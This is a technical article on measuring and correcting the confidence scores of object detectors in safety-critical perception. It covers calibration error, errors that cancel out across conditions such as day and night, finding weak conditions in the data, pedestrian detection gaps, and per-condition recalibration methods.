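# Correcting Classifier Confidence for Known Weaknesses in Safety-Critical Perception

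## Confidence scores and why average calibration can mislead

A perception system turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of the things around a car, a train or a robot. A neural network usually recognises the objects in camera images and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers would like to read that score as a probability, so that about 80% of the detections labelled "pedestrian" with a score of 0.8 are actually pedestrians. The true proportion is often different, and the gap can be much larger in some conditions, such as at night, in fog, or when objects are small and far away.

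Engineers who know of such a weakness can collect more data and retrain the network. They can also use recalibration, which leaves the network unchanged and passes its scores through a correcting function fitted after training. Recalibration takes far fewer resources than retraining. Engineers can fit one function for all conditions or a separate one for each.

The scores matter for safety because other parts of the vehicle could act on them. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists unreliable confidence information as one of nine concerns about neural networks in driving. With a reliable score, a vehicle could respond to a doubtful detection by giving more weight to another sensor, starting an emergency manoeuvre or handing control to the driver. If the score stays high when the network is wrong, the vehicle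 takes none of these steps.

### From camera image to decision

An object detector locates and classifies each object by outputting a rectangular box with a class label. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, describes the two common designs. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, with one network proposing candidate boxes and another classifying them and adjusting their edges. RetinaNet and the YOLO family classify and adjust a fixed set of starting boxes in a single pass. Both designs produce far more boxes than objects, with class scores for each box. Most of these scores are close to zero, and the software immediately discards the lowest. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set this threshold at 0.001 when running an unmodified YOLOv8x on road images in bad weather.

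Many of the remaining boxes are duplicates, with several around the same pedestrian. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the boxes that overlap it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021), in *From Black-box to White-box*, considered only RetinaNet's "person" boxes that scored at least 0.3, and counted 117,292 before suppression and 4,229 after it.

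Next, the deployed system discards any detection that scores below the operating threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, so that separate detections become one pedestrian with a position and a direction of travel. The tracker can also use the scores. Küppers, for example, feeds them into a running estimate of whether the object exists. Finally, the planner takes the tracks, usually together with data from other sensors, and chooses whether to brake, steer or carry on.

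Recalibration is a post-processing step between the network and the operating threshold, so it needs only the network's scores and boxes, and perhaps a label for the condition. It matters a good deal whether recalibration comes before or after duplicate boxes are suppressed. Schwaiger and colleagues found that the scores of Faster R-CNN were reasonably well calibrated before suppression but highly overconfident afterwards, with scores above the share of boxes that were correct. A likely reason is that suppression removes more correct boxes than false ones. Twenty boxes on one pedestrian all count as correct before suppression and only one remains afterwards, while a stray false box has few duplicates to remove. When the same group recalibrated before suppression, both of their detectors were overconfident afterwards. Engineers should therefore fit the correction to the boxes that the threshold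 and the tracker will receive.

### What calibration means for a detector

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(correct | score = s) = s.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example of calibration, in which 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. This definition specifies how often predictions in a group should be right, but not which ones.

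To check calibration on labelled data, engineers sort the outputs into bins by score, say ten bins of width 0.1, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that are correct. A plot of the second quantity against the first is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it. The plot has one drawback that Guo and colleagues point out, which is that a bin with five outputs looks the same as a bin with five thousand. The expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by weighting each gap by the size of its bin:

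ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m, n is the total number of outputs, accₘ is the share of outputs in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is the bin's average score. If a bin holds a tenth of all outputs, has an average score of 0.9, and 70% of its outputs are correct, it adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the error.

Guo and colleagues (2017) reported that the image classifiers of their day were overconfident, more so than the smaller networks of a decade earlier. That result is still widely repeated, but Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers of that time were among the best calibrated, and that architecture was a major factor. Engineers therefore have to measure whether a particular network is overconfident rather than assume it.

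Measuring a detector's calibration also requires a rule for matching boxes to real objects, to decide which boxes are correct. The usual rule counts a box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real object's box. The share of correct boxes is the detector's precision. Küppers and colleagues used precision to define the detection version of ECE in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), with the option of binning by the position and size of the box as well as by score.

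A stricter matching rule changes the measured calibration error even though every confidence score stays the same. For RetinaNet's "person" boxes, Schwaiger and colleagues measured an error of 16.2% at a required IoU of 0.5, 20.9% at 0.6 and 31.7% at 0.75. Small objects are affected most. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) calculate the effect of shifting a predicted box two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically from the true one. A box of 32 by 96 pixels still has an IoU of about 0.87 and counts as correct, while a box of 4 by 12 pixels has an IoU of only 0.30 and counts as false. Some of the apparent overconfidence on distant pedestrians may therefore come from the matching rule. Whether the rule is too strict depends on the use. A two-pixel error hardly matters for detecting that somebody is there, but it can matter when the point where the feet meet the road is used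 to estimate distance.

Three recalibration methods are common in the literature, and each needs labelled data not used in training. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw output z (the logit, before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1) by a single fitted constant. Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, fits two constants and returns σ(az + b), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so it can shift the scores as well as stretch or compress them. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. This flexibility helps when data are plentiful but can cause overfitting on a small sample, as *Labels in Extremes* (2024) warns.

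These simple methods compare well with more elaborate ones for detectors. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) applied isotonic regression to a transformer-based detector. The resulting detection calibration error on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, was more than seven points lower than with *Cal-DETR* (2023), which builds calibration into training.

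In their ordinary form, all three methods take only the score as input, so two boxes with a score of 0.8 get the same corrected score regardless of the lighting.

### Day and night at the same score

Suppose that a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.8, and that engineers check every one of them (the numbers are invented).

| Condition | Boxes scored 0.8 | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
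| Day | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| Night | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

Taken together, the boxes are perfectly calibrated. Their point in the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, they add nothing to the ECE, and a recalibration function fitted to the pooled data would leave their score of 0.8 unchanged. Yet at night 40% of the boxes are false, twice the 20% implied by the score. The score is five points too low for the 80% of boxes detected by day and twenty points too high for the 20% detected at night. Weighted by share of boxes, each error comes to four points, and the two cancel because they have opposite signs.

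The cancellation does not help anyone on the road at night. Throughout a night journey, every box scored 0.8 comes from the group in which 60% are correct, and the daytime scores that offset this by being too low belong to other journeys. The pooled figure also depends on how much night driving the dataset contains. If half of the boxes came from the night, as they might in a northern winter, the pooled share of correct boxes would be 72.5%, even if the network and its behaviour by day and by night stayed the same.

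Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, supply the theory behind such cases. They start from measures such as the squared difference between score and outcome, and divide the expected value into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the gap between a score and the average frequency at that score. Grouping loss comes from outputs that share a score but have different true probabilities. Irreducible loss is the randomness that would remain even if every score equalled the true probability. In the paper's example, which has the same structure as the day and night boxes, a score of 0.7 is right on average but covers one region where the frequency is 0.6 and another where it is 0.8.

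In the invented example, the average squared difference is 0.16 when every box gets 0.8, and 0.15 when day boxes get 0.85 and night boxes get 0.60. The calibration loss was already zero, so the whole reduction of 0.01 comes from the grouping loss. The 0.01 is only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because "night" may itself be a mixture, perhaps of lit streets where 75% of the boxes are correct and unlit roads where 45% are. False boxes are twice as common at night as a score of 0.8 suggests. Squared error reflects this problem, which ECE misses, but only slightly, because it is also an average and night boxes are a small part of it.

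Real networks show such differences. Perez-Lebel and colleagues detected grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, especially when the test data differed from the training data. Schwaiger and colleagues found larger calibration errors near image borders, which they attributed to objects cut off by the frame.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Lowering the night boxes' scores from 0.8 to 0.60 makes them match the fraction of those boxes that are correct. It does not help the detector find more pedestrians or show which 80 of the 200 boxes are false. Calibrating scores, missing fewer objects and better separating correct outputs from wrong ones are different aims, and a system can improve on one while staying the same or getting worse on another.

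Calibration error is calculated over the boxes a detector produces, so missed objects do not affect it. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m's calibration error improved slightly, from 0.021 in clear daytime scenes to 0.014 at night, but its mAP50, a standard summary of how well a detector finds and ranks objects at an IoU of 0.5, fell by 54%. The precision of its "person" boxes barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74, while the share of people it found dropped from 55% to 36%. Faster R-CNN had a far worse calibration error, between 0.20 and 0.28, but kept more of its clear-weather mAP50 than any of the YOLO models.

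A very low average calibration error calls for some caution, because low-scoring boxes can dominate the average. Boxes scored 0.02 are perfectly calibrated if 98% of them are wrong, and a detector can produce thousands of such boxes. Schwaiger and colleagues discarded all boxes scored below 0.3 to prevent this. An average error of 0.014 over all boxes could hide a large error among the few scored around 0.8, which a planner is likely to act on.

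To catch more objects without changing the network, engineers have to change which detections the system keeps. Taylor and colleagues fitted a threshold on clear days so that the expected miss rate, the share of real objects with no kept detection, would be at most 20%. At night, the miss rate with the same threshold was 28% to 36%. A lower threshold for night would recover some of those objects but also cause more false alarms. Correcting the scores accurately without changing the threshold can make the system miss more objects. If the operating threshold in the invented example stays at 0.7, lowering the night scores to 0.60 removes all 200 boxes, including the 120 that mark real objects.

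In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues consider a robot that must either stop or go, where driving into an obstacle is far worse than stopping unnecessarily. They want the classifier to be highly uncertain when it is wrong, so that the robot stops in most of those cases. Calibration does not guarantee this, because it does not require the scores to rank right outputs above wrong ones. A detector that gave every box a score of 0.8, with 80% of them correct, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which boxes to doubt.

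Recalibration does little to improve the ranking of boxes. Temperature scaling and logistic scaling, with the usual rising curve, preserve the order of the scores, and isotonic regression can only turn some neighbouring scores into ties. Separate functions for day and night can reorder boxes across the two conditions, so a daytime box scored 0.75 may rank above a night box scored 0.8. But the 120 correct boxes and 80 false ones at night all have a score of 0.60, and only further information can tell them apart. Taylor and colleagues propose taking some of that information from the detector itself, by estimating the probability that each box is real from its score, its size, its neighbours and the network's internal features.

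## Finding the conditions in which errors cluster

In the day and night example, engineers already knew where to split the data. With a real detector, they have to find the split. They can sort test results by human-labelled attributes, run an algorithm that searches for groups of failures, or study failures on the road. Each method can suggest a group in which errors cluster, but engineers then have to confirm it by counting errors in a proper sample of that group.

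### Sorting test results by condition

The simplest method is to sort images by condition, if they have labels for it. BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images from New York and the San Francisco area, includes weather and time-of-day labels for each image. Engineers run the detector on images kept out of training, match its boxes to the real objects, and compute the error rates for each condition.

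A detector can have a recall, precision or calibration problem in a given condition. Recall is the share of real objects with a kept detection, so it equals one minus the miss rate. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m had a recall problem with people at night. Faster R-CNN had a precision problem with cars in rain. Its recall was 81% in clear weather and 79% in rain, but its precision fell from 48% to 26%. DETR, a transformer-based detector, had a calibration problem because its scores were far too high in every condition.

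Recalibration directly addresses only the last of these. Low precision alone does not make the scores wrong, and engineers can counter it by raising the threshold or using a second sensor to confirm each detection.

The remedy for low recall depends on whether the network produced a box for the missing object. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, counted missed pedestrians at several confidence thresholds. The larger of their two YOLOv12 models missed 5.5% with no threshold, 27% at a threshold of 0.5 and 51% at 0.75. Most of the people missed at 0.5 therefore had a matching box with too low a score, and a lower threshold would recover them. Some of the matches with no threshold are probably luck, because a network outputs so many boxes. Detecting people who have no box requires retraining or another sensor.

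Mahin and colleagues report the calibration error of all five of their detectors in each condition. The clear images came from BDD100K, and the others from ACDC, a bad-weather dataset from ETH Zurich.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
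| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The choice of detector matters far more than the weather. All three YOLO models had a slightly lower error in bad weather than in clear weather, while Faster R-CNN and DETR had a higher one. The errors are absolute values, so they do not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but DETR's precision at night was between 6% and 35% depending on the class, so it was almost certainly overconfident.

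YOLO detectors may still need correction at night. Mahin and colleagues do not state the lowest score they included, so low-scoring boxes may dominate the average. They also pooled four classes, and cars made up 69% of the labelled objects at night, so the calibration of "person" boxes could be much worse than 0.014. The clear column also comes from a different dataset than the others, so some of the difference may come from the camera or the streets rather than the weather.

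### How much evidence a condition needs

An error rate for one condition is only as good as the number of objects behind it. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, built a method around this problem. They divide the operating conditions into situations, each a combination such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. If the detector found r real people in a situation and missed s, the estimated recall is

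E = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

Here a is the recall assumed before seeing any data, normally 0.5, and W is the weight of that assumption, which Herd and colleagues set to 2. These values have the same effect as adding two imaginary people, one found and one missed. E is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve that covers all possible values of the recall and narrows as the counts grow. Herd and colleagues also report an uncertainty, u = W / (r + s + W), which depends only on the number of people.

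The first test of the method was a simulation with eight situations, each a combination of rain, wind and time of day, with failure rates set in advance. Over 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates converged towards the true rates, with wider curves for the rarer situations. The simulation confirms that the arithmetic works if each situation has one constant failure rate.

For its test on real images, *CUBICS* trained YOLOv12 on BDD100K and ran it on the 10,000 validation images, counting every labelled person as one trial. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the paper's counts and are not given in the paper itself.

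| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.10–0.43 |

The pooled recall is almost exactly right for a clear day, but it is seven points too high for rain at night and far too high for fog at dawn or dusk. The raw recall in that fog is 5 out of 22, or 0.227, and adding the two imaginary people, one detected and one missed, raises it to 0.25.

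With so few people, the range matters more than the estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard range for a proportion p observed in n cases, and it behaves well in small samples:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 5/22, n = 22 and z = 1.96 for 95% coverage, the centre is 0.268 and the half-width is 0.167, so the range is 0.10 to 0.43. The detector might find anywhere from one in ten people in such fog to more than four in ten. Even the upper end is well below 0.65, so the weakness looks real, although its size is unknown. Herd and colleagues classify this situation as one where recall appears adequate but the uncertainty is high, which seems wrong for an estimate of 0.25. Their advice to collect more data there or restrict driving in such fog is still sound.

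The interval is still too narrow if several of the 22 people appear in the same image. People in one foggy frame share the fog, the exposure and often the distance, so a detector that misses one of them tends to miss the others. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of people per image and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If, for illustration, there were four people per image and ρ were 0.5, the 22 people would be equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the interval would run from 0.06 to 0.56. Successive frames from one drive cause the same problem. *CUBICS* treats every person as a separate trial, and Herd and colleagues list clustered failures among its limitations. They also do not state the score threshold behind their counts, so the recall figures are hard to compare with those of other studies.

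Next, they combined the situations again, weighting each by its frequency in the dataset. The recall was necessarily still 0.653, but the uncertainty u was 21 times that of the pooled estimate, because it now included the uncertainty from situations with little data and the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio was between 15 and 25.

Herd and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how fragile the estimates are. In the first, they varied the assumed recall a from 0.1 to 0.9, which moved the clear-day estimate from 0.6499 to 0.6503 and the foggy one from 0.217 to 0.283. Those shifts are small partly because W stayed at 2, and giving the prior more weight would move the foggy estimate more. The second experiment took the extreme case of a single truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. The raw recall is 0%, while *CUBICS*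 gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. That estimate comes mostly from the prior, so it is useful only as a sign that more data is needed.

The second experiment tested the effect of wrong condition labels. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into either snowy nights, for which they had plenty of data, or foggy dawns, for which they had little. Recall in both groups rose towards the clear-day value, and even a little wrong data visibly affected the foggy group. If 1% of the clear-day people (42 out of 4,242) were put in the foggy group, its raw recall would rise from 23% to about 50%. By the formula above, u would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the inflated recall would also look better supported. Herd and colleagues report that u increases as wrong data are added, which is hard to reconcile with their own formula. *CUBICS* has a partial safeguard for labels known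 to be doubtful. It splits each result between situations, so a miss with an 80% chance of having happened in rain adds 0.8 to the rainy misses and 0.2 to the dry ones.

Dividing the data into finer conditions quickly reduces the number of examples in each. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 situations. If the 24,650 people in the validation images were spread evenly across them, each situation would have about 24 people, hardly more than the foggy group. With that many small groups, the one that looks worst will look that bad partly by chance.

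### Searching for failures without labels

Labels cover only what somebody thought to record, so slice discovery algorithms look for weak groups without them. A slice is a subset of the data with something in common. *Domino* (2022) formally defines a model as weak on a slice if its performance there is worse than on the remaining data by more than a chosen margin. *Domino* represents images as points in a space where similar images lie close together, and looks for groups of points with many errors. A person then looks through the images in a group and tries to name what they share. The search needs data kept out of training because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so they make few errors on it.

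Such conditions are harder to find in object detection. A detector may miss one of ten pedestrians in a street scene because of what stands next to that person, rather than because of the scene as a whole. *GH-ESD* (2025) therefore argues for searching among individual objects and their spatial relations. It describes an earlier tool, HiBug2, in which a vision-language model writes descriptive tags for each object and a search then finds the combinations of tags associated with errors.

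The groups found by such a search can be misleading. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), models that do badly on a discovered slice often do no worse than usual on the complete group that the slice appears to represent. Suppose an algorithm returns 40 missed pedestrians, all under bridges, from a dataset that contains 600 pedestrians under bridges. The algorithm selected those 40 partly because they were errors, so the detector may still find pedestrians under bridges as often as it finds them elsewhere. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) therefore uses slices to form hypotheses and validates them in a separate step. Engineers need that step before they correct scores, because they will apply the correction to every box under a bridge.

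### Learning from failures on the road

A collision or near miss can also point to a weakness. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) cites the 2018 accident involving an Uber test car and attributes it to a low-confidence detection of a pedestrian. From one accident, engineers can list circumstances that may have mattered, such as the light or where the person crossed. To estimate the error rate in each circumstance, they still have to collect labelled examples and count the errors.

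Herd and colleagues propose gathering such counts in shadow mode, in which the network runs in a moving vehicle without influencing the driving. Shadow mode can cover far more road than a test set, but the data arrive unlabeled. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, nothing in its output reveals the error. To find it, engineers need another sensor, a later frame in which the person is plainly visible, or a human annotator. Fog that hides the person from the camera may also hide them from the other sensor. The experiments in *CUBICS* used simulated data and BDD100K images, so they do not show how well shadow mode would work with a fleet.

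### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Among groups defined by the object rather than the scene, pedestrians are the best studied, and the evidence on age is strong. Brandão added age labels to a set of urban photographs and tested 33 older detection methods. The 24 most accurate all missed children more often than adults, on average about 1.4 times as often. The dataset was small, with 589 people, 7% of them children, and none of the photographs were taken from a car.

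Later work on driving images found a larger gap between children and adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight neural detectors on four sets of street images, using only people at least 50 pixels high with little or no occlusion. In the revised version of the paper, the detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults on average. At night they missed 63% and 38%. The miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

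The evidence on skin tone has not held up in the same way. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that average precision on BDD100K was consistently between 4 and 10 points higher for people with lighter skin. They warned that their validation set had only 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. They calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 and 4,000, respectively. But they saw the same pattern on the larger training set and across many training runs.

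Li and colleagues at first reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 7.5 percentage points, and put that finding in their title. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, covers the same eight detectors and the same number of labelled people but no longer finds that gap. The average miss rates are 29.7% for darker skin and 30.2% for lighter skin, and three of the general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. The literature review in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the older result, so readers are likely to come across it. On present evidence, engineers have good reason to treat age as a known weakness, but skin tone still needs to be tested on each detector.

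Pose and occlusion also affect miss rates, and there is far more data on them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used labelled joints to derive the poses of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, their eight detectors had a miss rate 3 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car, and 6 points higher than for people facing away. People seen from the side are often crossing the road. Hiding a lower-body joint, as a parked car does, raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 12 for an upper-body joint and 5 for a head joint.

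The size of these gaps depends on the confidence threshold. With no threshold, the larger YOLOv12 model's miss rate was 5 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking pose. At a threshold of 0.5, it was 15 points higher. So much of the gap at 0.5 came from people the model had drawn a box around but gave lower scores.

### Groups that a vehicle can recognise

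A correction for a group of boxes is useful only if the vehicle can tell, while driving, which boxes belong to the group. Many groups that engineers can study in a labelled dataset do not meet this requirement.

| Group | Source of the label on the road | What a test set can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Night, rain | Clock, light or rain sensor, whole image | Recall, precision and calibration |
| Box height, position in the image | The detector's own box | Precision and calibration; recall by the true box |
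| Child, pose, dark clothing | A further classifier applied to the box | Miss rate only |

Night is the easiest condition to handle because it applies to the whole image. The vehicle can identify it even if the detector finds nobody, and can lower the threshold for every box in the frame. Box height is available for each detection, but a missed person has no box to measure. Engineers also have to use the height of the person's labeled box to compute recall, while a correction has to use the predicted height, so the same pedestrian can fall into different groups under the two measures.

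"Child" is much harder to use. The vehicle would need a second classifier to estimate age from the box, and that classifier would make its own mistakes, probably most often on the small, dark images where the detector is already weak. The test data also have a gap because, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out, a false alarm contains no person and so has no subgroup. A false box on a lamp post, for example, cannot be labeled as a child or an adult. Engineers can therefore count the children a detector misses, but they cannot calculate its precision on children or fit a function that makes scores for children match the share of detections that are correct.

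When engineers can't observe an attribute, they can sometimes use a related one that they can observe. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children partly because children have smaller boxes, and engineers can correct scores by box height without knowing anyone's age. It is unclear how much of the age gap this would close, but comparing children and adults with boxes of equal height would help to answer that. Height is not a substitute for pose, because the differences between poses barely changed when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis with only people taller than 110 pixels.

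## Recalibrating scores separately for each condition

Once engineers have confirmed a weakness in a group that the vehicle can recognise, fitting a correction takes little computing. A logistic map has two constants, so separate maps for day, night, rain and fog have eight in total. Most of the work is gathering labelled boxes for each condition and choosing a shape for the map. The shape matters because two maps can give the same scores to the boxes that revealed the weakness but different scores to most other boxes.

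### The procedure

1. Freeze the network, together with non-maximum suppression and every other step that comes before the correction.
2. Run the frozen detector on labelled images kept out of training.
3. Match each box to the labelled objects, and record y = 1 if it is correct and y = 0 if it is false.
4. Sort the boxes by condition, preferably with the same signal that the vehicle will use on the road.
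5. Fit one map from raw score to corrected score for each condition.
6. On the road, read the condition, apply its map to every box, and pass the corrected scores to the operating threshold and the tracker.

Suppression belongs in the first step because it can reverse the direction of the error. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that post-processing turned Faster R-CNN's underconfident object scores into overconfident ones.

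The choice of images in the second step matters just as much. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression twice to the same detector and tested both versions on COCO. The version fitted to other COCO images cut the calibration error from 12.8% to 1.3%, while the version fitted to Objects365, a different set of everyday photographs, raised it to 14.2%. There also have to be enough images. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) cautions that the guarantee from a small set can be too weak to be meaningful. Splitting the data by condition makes each set more representative but also smaller.

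Before the fifth step, engineers have to decide how to handle the thousands of boxes that score close to zero, which would otherwise dominate the fit. Kuzucu and colleagues leave out boxes below a first threshold, fit the map to the rest, and then choose a second threshold for the corrected scores. They set both thresholds separately for each class, by minimising a measure that combines false boxes, missed objects and badly placed boxes. On the road, a box has to pass both thresholds. In a condition where the detector scores real people very low, the first threshold can remove their boxes before the map is applied, even though the map might have raised their scores.

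### The shape of the map

Let s be the raw score and z = ln(s / (1 − s)) its log-odds, which are zero at a score of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. With a separate set of constants for each condition, the three common maps are

temperature: s′ = σ(z / T)

logistic: s′ = σ(az + b)

isotonic: s′ = g(s), where g never decreases

Temperature scaling is the special case of the logistic map with a = 1/T and b = 0. For both, engineers choose the constants that minimise the cross-entropy over the condition's boxes,

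−Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln s′ᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − s′ᵢ) ]

which penalises a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. Isotonic regression instead minimises the squared error Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(sᵢ))², and a simple procedure finds the answer. The software sorts the boxes by score and works upwards. Wherever the share of correct boxes falls from one score to the next, it merges the two and gives both their common average. Suppose that equal numbers of night boxes score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and that 20%, 50%, 44% and 60% of them are correct. The third share is lower than the second, so those two merge at 47%, and the corrected scores are 0.20, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.60.

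In the day and night example, the correction has to lower a night score of 0.8 to 0.6. A temperature of about 3.42 and a logistic map with a = 1 and an offset b of about −0.98 both do this, but they change other scores very differently.

| Raw night score | Temperature 3.42 | Offset −0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, so it raises scores below 0.5. The offset lowers every score, because it multiplies the odds of being correct by 0.375. With an operating threshold of 0.4, the system would keep a night box with a raw score of 0.3 after temperature scaling but discard it after applying the offset.

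Both corrections are plausible. The offset is exactly right if false boxes become more common at night relative to correct ones by the same factor at every score. Temperature is the better description if the network's low scores are too low and its high scores are too high. The boxes scored 0.8 can't distinguish the two maps because both fit them perfectly. Fifty night boxes scored about 0.3 probably could, since about 7 of them should be correct under the offset and about 22 under temperature.

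Kuzucu and colleagues offer some evidence that the offset matters for driving images. They ran Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a set of urban driving images, and measured the gap between a box's score and its IoU with the real object. Temperature scaling, fitted separately for each class, left an average gap of 12.7%. Adding an offset reduced the gap to 9.6%, and using isotonic regression instead reduced it to 9.0%. They fitted these maps by class rather than by weather or light, but the offset is the same kind of term.

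### Conditions with few examples

Isotonic regression needs many boxes across the range of scores, and even a map with only two fitted constants is unreliable when a condition has just a handful. Suppose engineers have 10 boxes in fog scored about 0.8, of which 3 (30%) are correct. The 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 11% to 60%. They could ignore the fog label and use the share from all poor-visibility conditions together, say 60%, but that would discard the only direct evidence about fog.

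Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. For k correct boxes out of n, the estimate is

p̂ = (k + m·p₀) / (n + m)

where p₀ is the share in the wider collection of conditions and m is the weight that engineers give it, counted in imaginary boxes. Herd and colleagues used the same arithmetic for recall in *CUBICS*, but with an assumed value of 0.5 instead of one learned from other conditions. The right m depends on how much conditions differ. If the true shares vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then m = 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.10² − 1 = 23. The estimate for fog becomes (3 + 13.8) / 33, or 0.51. Should the engineers later collect 200 boxes in fog and find 60 correct, it would move to 0.33, because the data would now far outweigh the imaginary boxes.

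The same idea works for a whole calibration map. Each condition gets an offset b + d, where b is shared by all conditions and d is the condition's own deviation. The fit minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty of d² / (2τ²) for each condition, where τ is the expected spread of the deviations. A condition with thousands of boxes has enough data to outweigh the penalty, while one with ten stays close to the shared offset.

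Partial pooling usually reduces the average error across many conditions, but the error is largest for unusual conditions. If only 30% of the boxes in fog are correct, a score of 0.51 is 21 points too high, and fog is where the vehicle most needs the lower figure. Engineers can reduce this overconfidence by pooling fog only with similar conditions, or by passing the planner a value from the lower end of the range.

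Küppers obtained a range for every corrected score by treating the constants of the calibration map as uncertain quantities, in a method called Bayesian confidence calibration. Each box gets a distribution of corrected scores, which is wide where the calibration data are sparse. This distribution describes uncertainty about the correction, in addition to the uncertainty that the detector's score already represents. Küppers developed the method for maps that depend on a box's size and position, but the idea isn't specific to those inputs.

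### Size and position as continuous inputs

Box height is a number, and cutting it into "small" and "large" makes the correction jump at the boundary. With a boundary at 50 pixels, a pedestrian whose box grows from 49 to 51 pixels as the car approaches would suddenly get a different correction. A smooth map avoids the jump by taking height as an input. In its simplest form it adds terms to the logistic map,

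s′ = σ(az + b + c₁x + c₂y + c₃w + c₄h)

where x and y give the centre of the box and w and h its width and height. All the boxes together determine the six constants, so boxes of one size help to set the correction for boxes slightly larger or smaller.

Küppers and colleagues tested maps of this kind on several pretrained detectors in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*. They fitted each map on 70% of the images in a validation set, measured the error on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of correct boxes in its bin, mostly gave the best results when the map used only the score. The logistic map and beta calibration, a more flexible relative, did better than binning when the map also used position and size.

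The number of cells probably explains the change. With five inputs and only three bins for each, histogram binning has 3⁵ = 243 cells, and many of them get few boxes. The calibration error measurement has the same problem, because Küppers and colleagues used five bins per input, which makes 3,125 cells. The random splits also took the fitting and test images from the same collection, so the results are weak evidence of how well recalibration would work in a new city or with a new camera.

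A linear term cannot describe every pattern. Schwaiger and colleagues found larger calibration errors near the image borders, and a linear term in x that lowers scores at the left edge would raise them at the right. Lowering both requires a squared term. Küppers also used versions that model how the inputs vary together, so a small box near the horizon can be corrected differently from one at the bottom of the image.

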